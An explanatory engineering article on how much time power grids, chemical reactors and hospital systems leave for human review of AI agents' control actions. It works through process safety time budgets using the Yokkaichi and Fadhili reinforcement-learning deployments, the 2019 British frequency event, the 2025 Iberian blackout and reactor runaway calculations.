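# Overseeing AI agents in power grids, chemical plants and hospitals when events move faster than human review

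## How plants are controlled and where AI agents now act in them

In an industrial setting, an AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and carry them out on physical equipment. The model may be a language model, like those behind chatbots, or a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a chemical factory, a power grid or a hospital's ventilation.

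One safeguard is to have a person review and approve each action the agent proposes before the equipment moves. This works on a plant that changes slowly, but some plants go from normal to dangerous in seconds or a few minutes, so the approval can come after the harm. Whether a form of oversight is adequate therefore depends on how quickly the plant can become dangerous and how long a person needs to respond. Estimating either requires knowing how plants ran before AI agents were introduced.

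### Feedback, setpoints and time constants

A room heater with a thermostat has most of the parts of an industrial control system. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target someone has set, and switches the heater on or off according to the difference. Then it measures again. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and the target is called the setpoint.

Suppose the room settles at 15 °C with the heater off and at 25 °C with the heater permanently on. When the heater comes on in the cold room, the temperature climbs quickly at first and then more and more slowly as it nears 25 °C. The time constant is the time the room takes to cover about 63% of the way to its new steady value. With a time constant of 60 minutes, the temperature after t minutes is

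T(t) = 25 − 10 · e^(−t/60)

which gives 21.3 °C after one hour, 23.6 °C after two and 24.5 °C after three.

Now set the thermostat to 20 °C, with the usual small gap, so that the heater starts at 19.5 °C and stops at 20.5 °C. Each swing between those limits takes about 12 minutes, and the thermostat switches the heater some 120 times a day. If the heater sticks on while the room is at 20 °C, the room reaches 24 °C after 97 minutes, which is plenty of time for someone to notice and pull the plug. Give the room a time constant of one minute instead of sixty and the same fault takes 97 seconds. Nothing else about the fault has changed. (Some plants are worse than the formula suggests, because they have no steady value to settle at. An overheating reaction produces heat faster the hotter it gets.)

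Most industrial loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which acts more smoothly than on-off control. It adds up three terms based on the present gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap accumulated over the past, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the controller by setting a weight for each term.

### Levels of control, and three places for an agent

A large plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops, and engineers arrange them in levels. The times below are typical orders of magnitude and vary between plants.

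| Level | What is there | Typical time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, circuit breakers | Continuous, or milliseconds |
| Loop control | PID controllers and simple logic, each holding a setpoint | Fractions of a second to a few seconds |
| Supervisory control | Operators' screens, and programs that adjust many setpoints together | Seconds to minutes |
| Site-wide supervision | Production plans, energy use, maintenance | Hours to days |

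In a chemical plant, the middle two levels usually run on a distributed control system, a network of controllers with shared operator screens. *CENTUM VP*, a product page from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, describes that system as human-machine interfaces, field control stations and a control network joining them. Interlocks and safety instrumented systems are separate from all this, and force the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the ordinary controls are doing.

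Yokogawa (2022), in a table of its own products, distinguishes three ways an AI agent can act in a plant. It can suggest setpoints to operators, who still run the plant themselves. It can enter the setpoints, a task operators did by hand, while the PID loops continue to maintain them. Or it can control the equipment directly by choosing how far a valve opens.

These positions differ in what can prevent or limit the effects of an agent's bad choice on the plant. If the agent only gives advice, a person can disregard it. If the agent chooses setpoints, a PID loop will smooth the move to a poor setpoint but will still hold the plant there as steadily as it would at a good one. If the agent controls equipment directly, only the equipment's limits and the separate safety systems remain.

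Automatic action without case-by-case human approval predates AI agents. The thermostat switches 120 times a day without anyone approving each switch, and a breaker has to clear an electrical fault within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve its opening. People approve the control logic beforehand, after analysis and testing. Fast automatic control has always relied on this advance approval.

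An engineer can use a PID controller's three weights and a model of the plant to work out how the loop will respond to a disturbance, but nobody can do the same by reading the parameters of the large learned models that now make control decisions. These models are also more general. Yokogawa's definition of "autonomous control AI" includes the ability to handle, to a certain extent, situations the AI has not met before. This ability is commercially attractive, but it makes the system hard to certify because usually nobody has tested the AI in those situations.

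### The time budget

Process safety time limits every form of oversight. It is the time from a failure in the process, or in its control system, to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, takes this definition from the international standard IEC 61508-2. It adds that the safety system should be quick enough under worst-case conditions, so the relevant figure is the shortest credible time, not the average.

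Most of that time is not available for deciding anything. Sensors take time to register the fault, valves take time to travel, and the plant takes time to respond once they have moved. What is left is the available decision time:

available decision time = process safety time − detection − equipment movement − plant lag − margin

In a hypothetical plant, a vessel boils over 120 seconds after its cooling fails. The sensor and alarm take 10 seconds to register the fault. The emergency cooling valve takes 20 seconds to open, and the extra cooling takes another 30 seconds to start lowering the temperature. The designer keeps a margin of 20 seconds. The available decision time is therefore 120 − 10 − 20 − 30 − 20 = 40 seconds.

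If a decision must reach the equipment within 40 seconds of the alarm and the operator needs 90, case-by-case approval takes 50 seconds too long. The agent's computing time also counts toward the 40 seconds, so an agent that takes 15 seconds to produce a proposal leaves the reviewer 25.

The deductions also do not shrink when the plant gets faster, because they depend on the sensor, the valve and the pipework. If the same equipment is fitted to a vessel that boils over after 60 seconds, the sum is −20 seconds, so even an instant decision by a reviewer or an agent would come too late. The remedies then are a faster valve, earlier detection, or a way to keep the vessel from reaching that condition.

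While the plant is steady, waiting an hour for approval of a more economical setpoint loses only that hour's savings. When the agent is responding to a disturbance, every second of waiting reduces the time left to respond. A harmful command from the agent is itself a failure in the control system, so under EEMUA's definition the process safety time begins when that command takes effect.

### Agents that drive equipment directly

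The best-documented case is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The company was formerly the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves are critical to the liquid level and to the use of waste heat and steam. Operators had to set these valves by hand because changes in the weather upset the column too often for the PID loops or the site's advanced process control, a model-based program that adjusts setpoints, to manage them.

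A reinforcement-learning agent now sets both. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). The agent learned on a simulator that the project team built from the plant's design information. The team then checked its choices against past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account based on interviews with plant staff, operators at this stage typed the agent's valve values into the control system themselves. This amounted to case-by-case approval, and the team dropped it once they had some confidence in the agent.

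The agent then ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it was formally adopted after almost a year of field testing, with steam use 40% lower than under manual control and no problems observed. The agent keeps the level within about 5% of its target, but the staff would like it within 2%. One trouble-free year on one column is encouraging but limited evidence. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a year without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three a year.

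The site's existing interlocks, emergency shutoff and fire protection remain in place around the agent. The companies also planned responses to an AI malfunction, and staff can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. For these two valves, that presumably means returning to manual control, so the fallback depends on operators who still know how to do the job.

In the interviews, a member of the plant's staff described getting several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but the operators on shift had no quick way to tell an ingenious move from a faulty one and wanted a second opinion before using the off switch. There may well be time for a phone call on a column whose main disturbances are rain, snow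 and changes in air temperature, but the invented vessel's 40 seconds are too short for one.

The larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control acid gas removal there, which uses an amine solvent to strip corrosive and toxic components from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them through its existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. The plant initially used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention. These are the supplier's figures, published before the detailed evaluation was finished.

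Yokogawa's announcements and its Yokkaichi account do not state how often the agents act. Anyone assessing a similar installation should ask for that number first. A supervisor has time to look at each valve move if an agent makes one every ten minutes, but not if it makes one every second, even if the plant responds slowly.

Direct control by AI is also becoming an ordinary product feature. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, gives 19 November 2026 as the start of sales for CENTUM R7.02, a version of its main control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. Customers have installed CENTUM systems at more than 30,000 facilities since 1975, according to Yokogawa's *Distributed Control System (DCS)*. It is unclear how many of them will turn on the new functions, but a site will no longer need a special research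 project to try them.

### Agents that advise or write control logic

Other suppliers have so far given their agents less direct control over equipment. In July 2026, Emerson, an American automation company, released agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants. According to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026), they help operators resolve issues more quickly, so they appear to be advisory. If so, the operator still takes the action, and the time the operator spends reading the advice counts against the time budget.

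In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that works at the design stage. It explains and checks the control logic of an existing plant and builds new control modules from engineering data. This work is not time-critical, because engineers can take days to test what the agent has written. But a mistake that survives testing ends up in the fast loop, where nobody reviews individual actions.

### Where language models are trusted to act

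The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are reinforcement-learning controllers that work on numerical data. Language models are used differently. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey from September 2026, Du and Chan reviewed work on vehicles, robots, communication networks, power systems and industrial plants. They found that language models mostly act as slow supervisors, revising goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller runs the fast loop.

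Their model of the arrangement is short. The fast controller computes its command u from the state of the plant x and a set of parameters θ:

u(t) = κ(x(t); θₖ)

The language model supplies θₖ, which might be a setpoint, a constraint or a choice of operating mode, and the value stays in force until the next call. The model takes time to answer, so the measurements behind each θₖ are already old when it arrives. If a call fails, the previous value remains in force. Du and Chan treat these effects as delay and lost messages, engineering problems for which control theory has had tools for decades.

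Wrong answers are harder to handle. Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error, θₖ = θₖ* + δₖ. If the fast loop is stable against disturbances and δₖ has a known bound, the plant's deviation is bounded too. For example, if the person setting a thermostat is never off by more than 2 °C, the room ends up no more than about 2 °C from where it should be. Nobody has a general bound on this error for language models. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its error rate cannot be inferred from the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. Du and Chan therefore call their result a design template, not a theorem, and regard the missing bound as the field's central open problem.

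Stability alone would not make a plant safe, because a stable controller can hold it at an unsafe setting. A stable thermostat set to 35 °C will keep a room at 35 °C if the heater is strong enough. The survey therefore puts a further filter between the model's output and the equipment, to reject or correct any command that would take the plant outside its safe limits.

The literature contains few examples of language models controlling plants directly. The survey's example from a live plant is a greenhouse, where researchers compared how well several versions of a GPT-4o controller held the climate to a target. Du and Chan think this kind of use suits slow plants that tolerate delay, and see it mainly as a way to test what the models can do. They describe the models' competence as real but uneven, with no guarantees. For power systems, they list language-model agents that manage grid operations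 and others that regulate voltage on distribution networks as the network layout changes. They criticize evaluation across physical systems for still relying on simulation and open-loop tests, in which an agent's actions don't affect what it observes next.

The paper's main thesis is that guarantees weaken as the language model moves closer to the fast control loop. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the paper sorts methods into categories partly by which guarantee still holds, and some of the pattern follows from that sorting. The underlying mechanism is still sound. Engineers can verify a program that a model wrote in advance, and they can put a tested controller underneath a model that only changes setpoints. If the model sets the valve position itself, they can do little more than filter its output.

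Language models are kept out of the fast loop because they are too slow and their error is unbounded. The second reason may outlast the first, since smaller models running on site are already cutting the delay, but a faster model would not bound the error. Du and Chan say that the supervisory role reflects what engineers can currently prove and is not a fundamental barrier. They expect that a language model working nearer the actuator would still need a fast, certified filter to provide the guarantee. The reinforcement-learning agents already at the actuator are in a similar position. In its accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili, Yokogawa describes simulator training, checks of the agents' reliability and the plants' existing safety functions, but does not mention a formal proof of stability.

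## Working out how much time a power grid leaves

A power grid has several process safety times because its hazards develop at different speeds. Frequency can leave its safe range within seconds after a power station fails. A voltage problem may build up over minutes and then become uncontrollable within seconds, and an overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat. An AI agent on a grid may affect all three, so its designer needs a separate process safety time for each.

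### Why frequency falls when a generator stops

Most large power stations make electricity with heavy rotors that turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. In Europe the nominal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. If a station suddenly disconnects, customers keep using the same amount of power. The energy stored in the remaining rotors makes up the shortfall, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls.

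The energy in a rotor depends on the square of its speed. If the rotors hold energy E₀ at the nominal frequency f₀, then at frequency f they hold

E = E₀ · (f/f₀)²

After a loss of power ΔP, this energy drains away at the rate ΔP. Differentiating the expression at f = f₀ gives

initial rate of fall = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · E₀)

In words, it is the nominal frequency times the lost power, divided by twice the stored rotational energy.

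On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost 1,131 MW of generation within about a second. The company that ran the system at the time estimated the stored energy just beforehand at 219,632 megavolt-ampere-seconds, a figure it gives in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). That is about 219.6 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), enough to supply the country's 29 GW of demand for seven and a half seconds. The initial rate of fall was therefore

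50 × 1.131 ÷ (2 × 219.6) = 0.129 Hz per second

At 48.8 Hz, relays start to disconnect customers automatically. If that counts as the harmful event, the frequency has 1.2 Hz to fall, which takes 9.3 seconds at a constant rate. The operator estimates stored energy with a model rather than measuring it directly, and a comparison table in National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) lists 210 GW·s instead, which would shorten the time to 8.9 seconds.

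The real fall is not quite a straight line, because some motors draw less power as the frequency drops. The usual British assumption is that demand falls by 2.5% for each hertz, or D = 0.725 GW per hertz on that afternoon. With this effect included, and still no reserve power, the drop after t seconds is

drop = (ΔP/D) · (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = 2E₀/(f₀ · D)

This is the same kind of curve as the heated room's, with a time constant τ of about 12 seconds. The frequency then takes about 18 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, but this result depends heavily on the assumption. Australia's system operator recently lowered the value it assumes from 3% to 1% per hertz, and at 1% the British figure would be 11 seconds. Since the process safety time is the shortest credible time, a designer should work with nine or ten seconds rather than 18.

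National Grid ESO had several kinds of reserve to meet such a loss.

| Reserve | What starts it | Time to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced response, mostly batteries | Automatic | Starts within 0.5 seconds |
| Primary response | Automatic | In full within 10 seconds |
| Secondary response | Automatic | In full within 30 seconds |
| Rapid Start | Control room | Under 2 minutes |
| Short Term Operating Reserve | Control room | Usually up to 20 minutes |

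If Rapid Start takes the full two minutes, subtracting that from 9.3 seconds leaves about −111 seconds, before any allowance for detection or a margin. Even instant approval by a reviewer would come far too late. Batteries took about four seconds to deliver their power in 2019, which would leave about five seconds for detection, decision and margin together. So the automatic reserves have to run on advance approval, whether a simple relay or a learned model controls them.

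### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The event began with a lightning strike on a 400 kV line north of London. The times below come from the operator's log, converted to seconds after the fault.

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.074 s | Circuit breakers have cleared the fault at both ends of the line |
| 0.2 to 0.3 s | Hornsea offshore wind farm drops from 799 MW to 62 MW |
| About 1 s | A steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station trips, taking 244 MW; small generators disconnect too |
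| 11 s | Automatic response has delivered at least 650 MW |
| 25 s | The fall stops at 49.1 Hz |
| From about 27 s | The control room instructs 400 MW of reserve (logged as "since 16:53") |
| 45 s | Frequency is back up to 49.2 Hz |
| 58 s | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips, taking 210 MW |
| 76 s | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and relays disconnect 931 MW of demand |
| 85 s | Staff at Little Barford trip the other gas turbine by hand, taking 187 MW |
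| 107 s | The control room starts instructing generators to restore the frequency (16:54:20) |
| 282 s | Frequency is back at 50 Hz |

About 1.1 million customers lost power for 15 to 45 minutes. Disconnecting some customers to keep the power on for the rest is a drastic kind of interlock, and it worked as intended.

Much of the generation went offline because of its own protection or control equipment. At Hornsea, the turbine controllers reacted wrongly to an electrical resonance and the turbines shut themselves down. They were running on the manufacturer's standard settings, and an outage on part of the wind farm's connection had weakened its internal network. The compliance process had found no problem there. At Little Barford, the steam turbine tripped because its three speed signals disagreed.

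The small generators tripped on relays meant to protect them if their part of the network is cut off from the main grid. Some of these relays react to a sudden shift in the voltage waveform, and they disconnected about 150 MW straight after the lightning strike. Others react when the frequency changes faster than 0.125 Hz per second. By the formula, the two large stations' initial loss of 981 MW would change the frequency by 0.112 Hz per second, just under that limit. Adding the 150 MW from small generators would raise the rate to 0.129, just over it, and about 350 MW more then disconnected. With 1,481 MW gone, the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 7.1 seconds if it fell at a constant rate.

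In *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (2021), MacIver, Bell and Nedd of the University of Strathclyde simulated the event second by second and matched the simulation to measured frequency. They estimated that the rate-of-change relays disconnected about 430 MW, more than the operator's figure. The grid lost another 200 MW net when the frequency fell past 49 Hz, where nothing was supposed to trip. The relays at 48.8 Hz then reduced net demand by only about 330 MW, probably because the circuits they opened also carried about 600 MW of small generation. In all, more than 1.43 GW of small generation disconnected, slightly more than the two large stations lost.

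Calculating the time available requires the trip settings of all nearby equipment, including customers' equipment. About 60 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician with a laptop to restart them. An engineer who had based the calculation on the largest single generator alone would have overestimated the time.

Most of the delay was in the equipment, and the control room was not especially slow. According to MacIver and colleagues, it gave its first reserve instructions as early as 30 seconds into the event, but the extra power only became visible in the frequency trace at around 80 seconds, after the disconnection. The first report from a distribution company that customers had lost supply also came late, reaching the control room at 16:56, at least two minutes after the relays had acted. People were more useful afterwards, when they brought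 on 1,240 MW to restore the frequency and then allowed the distribution companies to reconnect customers region by region.

Automatic reserves need checking too. The operator had contracted 1,338 MW of response and planned on 90% of it arriving. It later judged that performance had been broadly in line with this. MacIver and colleagues estimate that only about 81% arrived, and that full delivery would have kept the frequency above 49 Hz and avoided the disconnection. Their figure depends on fitting a model to one frequency trace, and unnoticed losses could have masked some of the response, but the fit is close. If they are right, the roughly 260 MW of missing automatic power mattered more than anything a person could have done in those 76 seconds.

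Another loss that summer supports this. On 1 July a cable from Belgium tripped while carrying 1,000 MW, when the system held 201 GW·s of stored energy. The calculated initial rate of frequency fall was 0.124 Hz per second, nearly the same as on 9 August. But the loss stayed at 1,000 MW, which the automatic response could cover, and the frequency never went below 49.5 Hz.

### Voltage and the Iberian blackout

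Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between generators and the network's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so grid operators counter the voltage rise with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power when someone connects them.

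Voltage has no formula as compact as the one for frequency, but a rough estimate of the time left is the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which generators trip, divided by the rate of rise. If the voltage on a 400 kV grid is climbing by 0.25 kV per second, it takes 80 seconds to rise from 420 kV to a trip setting of 440 kV, but only 20 seconds from 435 kV. The rate is invented, but the voltages are real. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to go up to 435 kV, while most of Europe stops at 420 kV. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so for some of them there was no gap between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which they could trip.

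On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the official investigation. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel called the blackout the first in Europe to be caused by too much voltage.

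The voltage began to climb at many points at 12:32:00, just after large wind and solar plants had cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants were operating at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. In generators without ramp limits (caps on how fast output may change), some of these changes were as abrupt as throwing a switch, according to the panel's press slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

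At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, solar plants near Badajoz dropped 727 MW, and within another two seconds several provinces lost 928 MW more. Each trip left less equipment absorbing reactive power and raised the voltage for the remaining generators. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first major trip, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

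The official voltage limits would have given a misleading estimate of the time available. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European range, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The panel found that the protection settings at many generating sites did not match the rules or the needs of the system. Some sites measured voltage away from the point where they joined the grid, and others tripped instantly without waiting for a brief peak to pass. A designer working out the process safety time for a voltage problem therefore needs to know the settings in use at each site and where each site measures voltage.

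Spain still had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, since only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when grid oscillations were causing low voltage. To reconnect them, operators had to choose which ones to use and switch them by hand, and they did not have enough time for either. Detection was also difficult because operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators were supplying, pv magazine reported.

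The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that such fixed devices cannot replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide. These positions are compatible. A reactor switches on or off as a block, which suits a voltage rise that lasts a minute, and automatic switching might well have had time to act in the 57 seconds before the first major trip. Once generators were tripping within a second or two of each other, the grid needed equipment that adjusts continuously.

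The automatic disconnection of customers that had saved Great Britain's grid also operated in Spain and Portugal, but it could not stop the collapse. It is designed to correct a shortage of power, and it tends to raise the voltage because it lightens the load on the lines. According to the panel's simulations, more stored rotational energy would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe either. An emergency safeguard has to match the hazard as well as be fast enough, so an assessor should not accept a frequency safeguard as evidence that an agent's voltage mistakes are covered.

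Some details of the sequence are uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that some owners had no recordings of why their generators tripped, and that not all clocks agreed closely enough to establish the exact order of events. These gaps make it harder to tell which trip caused which, but they hardly change the time budget, since a second either way would not have left time for manual switching.

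Operators knew the grid was vulnerable well before 12:32, but their remedies were slow. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reported that Red Eléctrica asked to reduce the flow of power to Portugal, but the Portuguese operator agreed to start no earlier than 12:45. Red Eléctrica also asked for more thermal power stations to help control the voltage. The fastest one available needed about 90 minutes to start, and it began warming up only minutes before the collapse. Even if an AI agent had spotted the danger at noon and received immediate approval, that station would not have been ready until about 13:30. Earlier warning would have helped only if it led to actions that took effect sooner.

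An agent could also cause this kind of problem without operating any voltage equipment. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives the example of solar plants that cut their output quickly when electricity prices turn negative. An agent that schedules a solar fleet would treat this as an ordinary commercial decision, and the owner may see no reason to supervise it as a safety matter. If the plants run at a fixed power factor and nothing limits how fast their output changes, the cut disturbs the grid's voltage within seconds.

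### Grid tasks that leave minutes

Overloaded lines usually leave more time because metal takes a while to warm up. When one line trips, its current moves to the others, and their conductors heat up, expand and sag towards the ground. The heating is proportional to the square of the current, and a simple estimate of how long it takes uses the time constant again.

Take an invented line whose conductor is at 60 °C in air at 20 °C. Its limit is 75 °C and its time constant is 10 minutes. A neighbouring line trips and the current rises by 30%. The heating goes up by a factor of 1.3², or 1.69, so the conductor will settle 67.6 °C above the air instead of 40 °C above it. Its temperature after t minutes is

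T(t) = 87.6 − 27.6 · e^(−t/10)

which reaches 75 °C after 7.8 minutes, or about 470 seconds. Suppose the alarm takes 10 seconds, a fast hydroelectric station needs 120 seconds to change the flow, and the designer keeps a margin of 60 seconds. The conductor starts to cool almost as soon as the current falls, so the plant's own lag is close to zero. That leaves 280 seconds for an agent to make a proposal and a person to judge it. With a 50% rise in current, the line reaches its limit after 3.6 minutes and the same deductions leave only about 24 seconds.

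This estimate holds only if temperature is what limits the line. Relays that act on current can open a circuit long before the metal gets hot. On 8 January 2021, the European grid split in two after one coupler between two busbars at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia tripped on overcurrent. Several other transmission elements then went out in a very short time, according to ENTSO-E's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021). Anyone who relies on the minutes a warming conductor provides should first confirm that no relay will trip at the expected current.

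Some frequency work is also slow enough for a person to review. National Grid ESO forecast the likely rate of fall for each half-hour and adjusted the system in advance, either by limiting the largest possible loss or by running more generators with heavy rotors. Limiting the loss was about ten times cheaper. An agent could make such plans, and a person could check them with the formula. For example, if a cheaper plan cut the stored energy from 220 to 150 GW·s, the time to reach 48.8 Hz after a loss of 1,131 MW would fall from 9.3 seconds to 6.4. The reviewer would have many minutes to notice this and ask whether the automatic reserves are fast enough.

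Slow actions that seem unrelated to the fast hazard need the same check. In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, the grid oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, cutting exports and reconnecting lines, and the oscillations died down. But the lines were now more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. If an agent had proposed those steps, a reviewer could have had time to read the proposal and might reasonably have approved it. To judge it properly, the reviewer would also have needed to know how close the new voltage would be to the settings at which generators trip.

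## Working out how much time a chemical reactor or a hospital ward leaves

The time people have to respond to a fault in a chemical reactor depends mainly on how hot the reactor is when the fault occurs. The same fault in the same vessel can leave 44 minutes at one temperature and less than four when the vessel is 40 °C hotter. An AI agent that controls the temperature therefore also controls how long people have to correct its mistakes. In a hospital, ventilation affects room pressure, airborne infection and temperature, which change at such different speeds that each needs its own estimate of the time available.

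### Why a reaction runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat, which a water jacket or coil has to remove. The rate of removal is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant, so it rises linearly with the reactor's temperature, but heat production rises exponentially because the reaction speeds up by a roughly constant factor every few degrees. Once production overtakes removal, the mixture gets hotter and the reaction speeds up further, a process called thermal runaway. The main danger is usually pressure, which HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns can burst the vessel.

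Salim and Sharratt's training slides, *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (2019), plot the rates of heat production and heat removal against temperature. With adequate cooling, the two curves cross twice. The lower crossing is stable because, if the reactor warms a little, removal exceeds production and the temperature falls back. Above the upper crossing, production exceeds removal and the temperature keeps climbing.

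Suppose a mixture releases 10 watts of heat per kilogram at 400 kelvin (K), which is 127 °C. Its heat capacity is 2,000 J/kg·K, so 2,000 joules warm a kilogram by one kelvin, the same size as a degree Celsius. Its activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction speeds up with temperature, is 100 kJ/mol. The cooling jacket removes 1 watt per kilogram for each kelvin between the mixture and the coolant, which is at 390 K. The reactor stays at 400 K, where heat production and removal are both 10 watts per kilogram. They are equal again at the upper crossing, 408 K.

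Now an agent lets the coolant warm by one kelvin to save energy. The curves no longer cross, so the reactor has no steady temperature and will run away. If the reactants do not run low, the first 10 K take about eight hours, the next 10 K a little over an hour, and the rest of the runaway less than half an hour. An operator who looked at the trend during the first shift would see a rise of about one degree an hour. Dirt in the jacket that cut heat transfer by 5% would have the same result.

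### Time to maximum rate

A large reactor that loses its cooling sheds very little heat through its walls, so engineers treat it as adiabatic, meaning that no heat escapes. The adiabatic time to maximum rate is the time such a mixture takes to reach its fastest reaction:

time to maximum rate = c · R · T² / (q · E)

Here c is the heat capacity, R is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K), T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat release rate at that temperature, and E is the activation energy.

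The formula is easier to follow in two parts. A rise of R · T²/E multiplies the heat release by about 2.7, and for the invented mixture at 400 K this is 13.3 K. The initial heating rate is q/c, or 0.005 K per second. The time to maximum rate is how long the mixture would take to warm by 13.3 K if it kept to that initial rate. It actually speeds up, and the exponential growth then takes it through the rest of the runaway in the same total time. At 400 K the sum is

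2,000 × 8.314 × 400² ÷ (10 × 100,000) = 2,660 seconds

or about 44 minutes. The heat release has to be worked out afresh for each starting temperature.

| Starting temperature | Heat release | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 380 K (107 °C) | 2.1 W/kg | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 10 W/kg | 44 minutes |
| 420 K (147 °C) | 42 W/kg | 12 minutes |
| 440 K (167 °C) | 154 W/kg | 3.5 minutes |

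Around 400 K, each rise of about 10 K halves the time. Someone who raised T to 440 K in the formula but left q at 10 W/kg would get 54 minutes, a dangerous overestimate that is 15 times the correct figure. The formula assumes a single reaction that does not use up its reactants, so real mixtures need laboratory tests.

Forty-four minutes is still too long a deadline for restoring the cooling. Once the invented reactor passes 408 K, its normal cooling can no longer bring it back under control, even if someone repairs it. Salim and Sharratt call the time taken to reach this point the time of no return, and advise that emergency cooling take effect before then. Without cooling, the mixture goes from 400 K to 408 K in about 20 minutes. If the cooling fails when the reactor is at 405 K, only about six minutes remain.

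To turn these figures into a time budget, suppose a sensor takes 40 seconds to register the failure, the backup cooling valve takes 20 seconds to open, the cooling takes a minute to work, and the designer keeps a two-minute margin. Subtracting these leaves a person about 16 minutes to decide after a failure at 400 K and about two minutes after one at 405 K. An agent that ran the reactor 5 K hotter to improve the yield would cut the review time by 14 minutes, and the yield figures would not show the loss.

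Measured mixtures follow the same pattern. In *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process*, Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the liquids from one step in making an agricultural chemical and estimated how long each would take to reach its peak rate of decomposition.

| Liquid | 24 hours left at | 8 hours left at | 1 hour left at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitration mixture | 95.7 °C | 105.4 °C | 126.9 °C |
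| Mixture after quenching with water | 37.9 °C | 50.5 °C | 80.1 °C |

The nitration runs at no more than 27.5 °C, but if cooling failed while all the feed was still unreacted, the intended reaction could heat the mixture by about 82 °C, to 109 °C. Interpolation between the measurements indicates that decomposition would then reach its fastest rate in five or six hours. The quenched mixture is normally at 30 °C, so a rise of only 8 °C would bring it to the temperature at which decomposition takes 24 hours to reach its fastest rate. An assessor therefore has to consider the temperature a mixture could reach after a failure as well as its normal operating temperature.

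Chemical engineers usually sort these times into broad bands. In the scheme that Salim and Sharratt teach, a time above 24 hours counts as a low probability of runaway, because there is time for emergency measures, and a time under one hour falls in the worst band. This is adequate for screening chemical processes but too coarse for designing an agent's oversight. It puts 44 minutes and 3.5 minutes in the same band, although a person could do a good deal in 44 minutes and almost nothing in 3.5.

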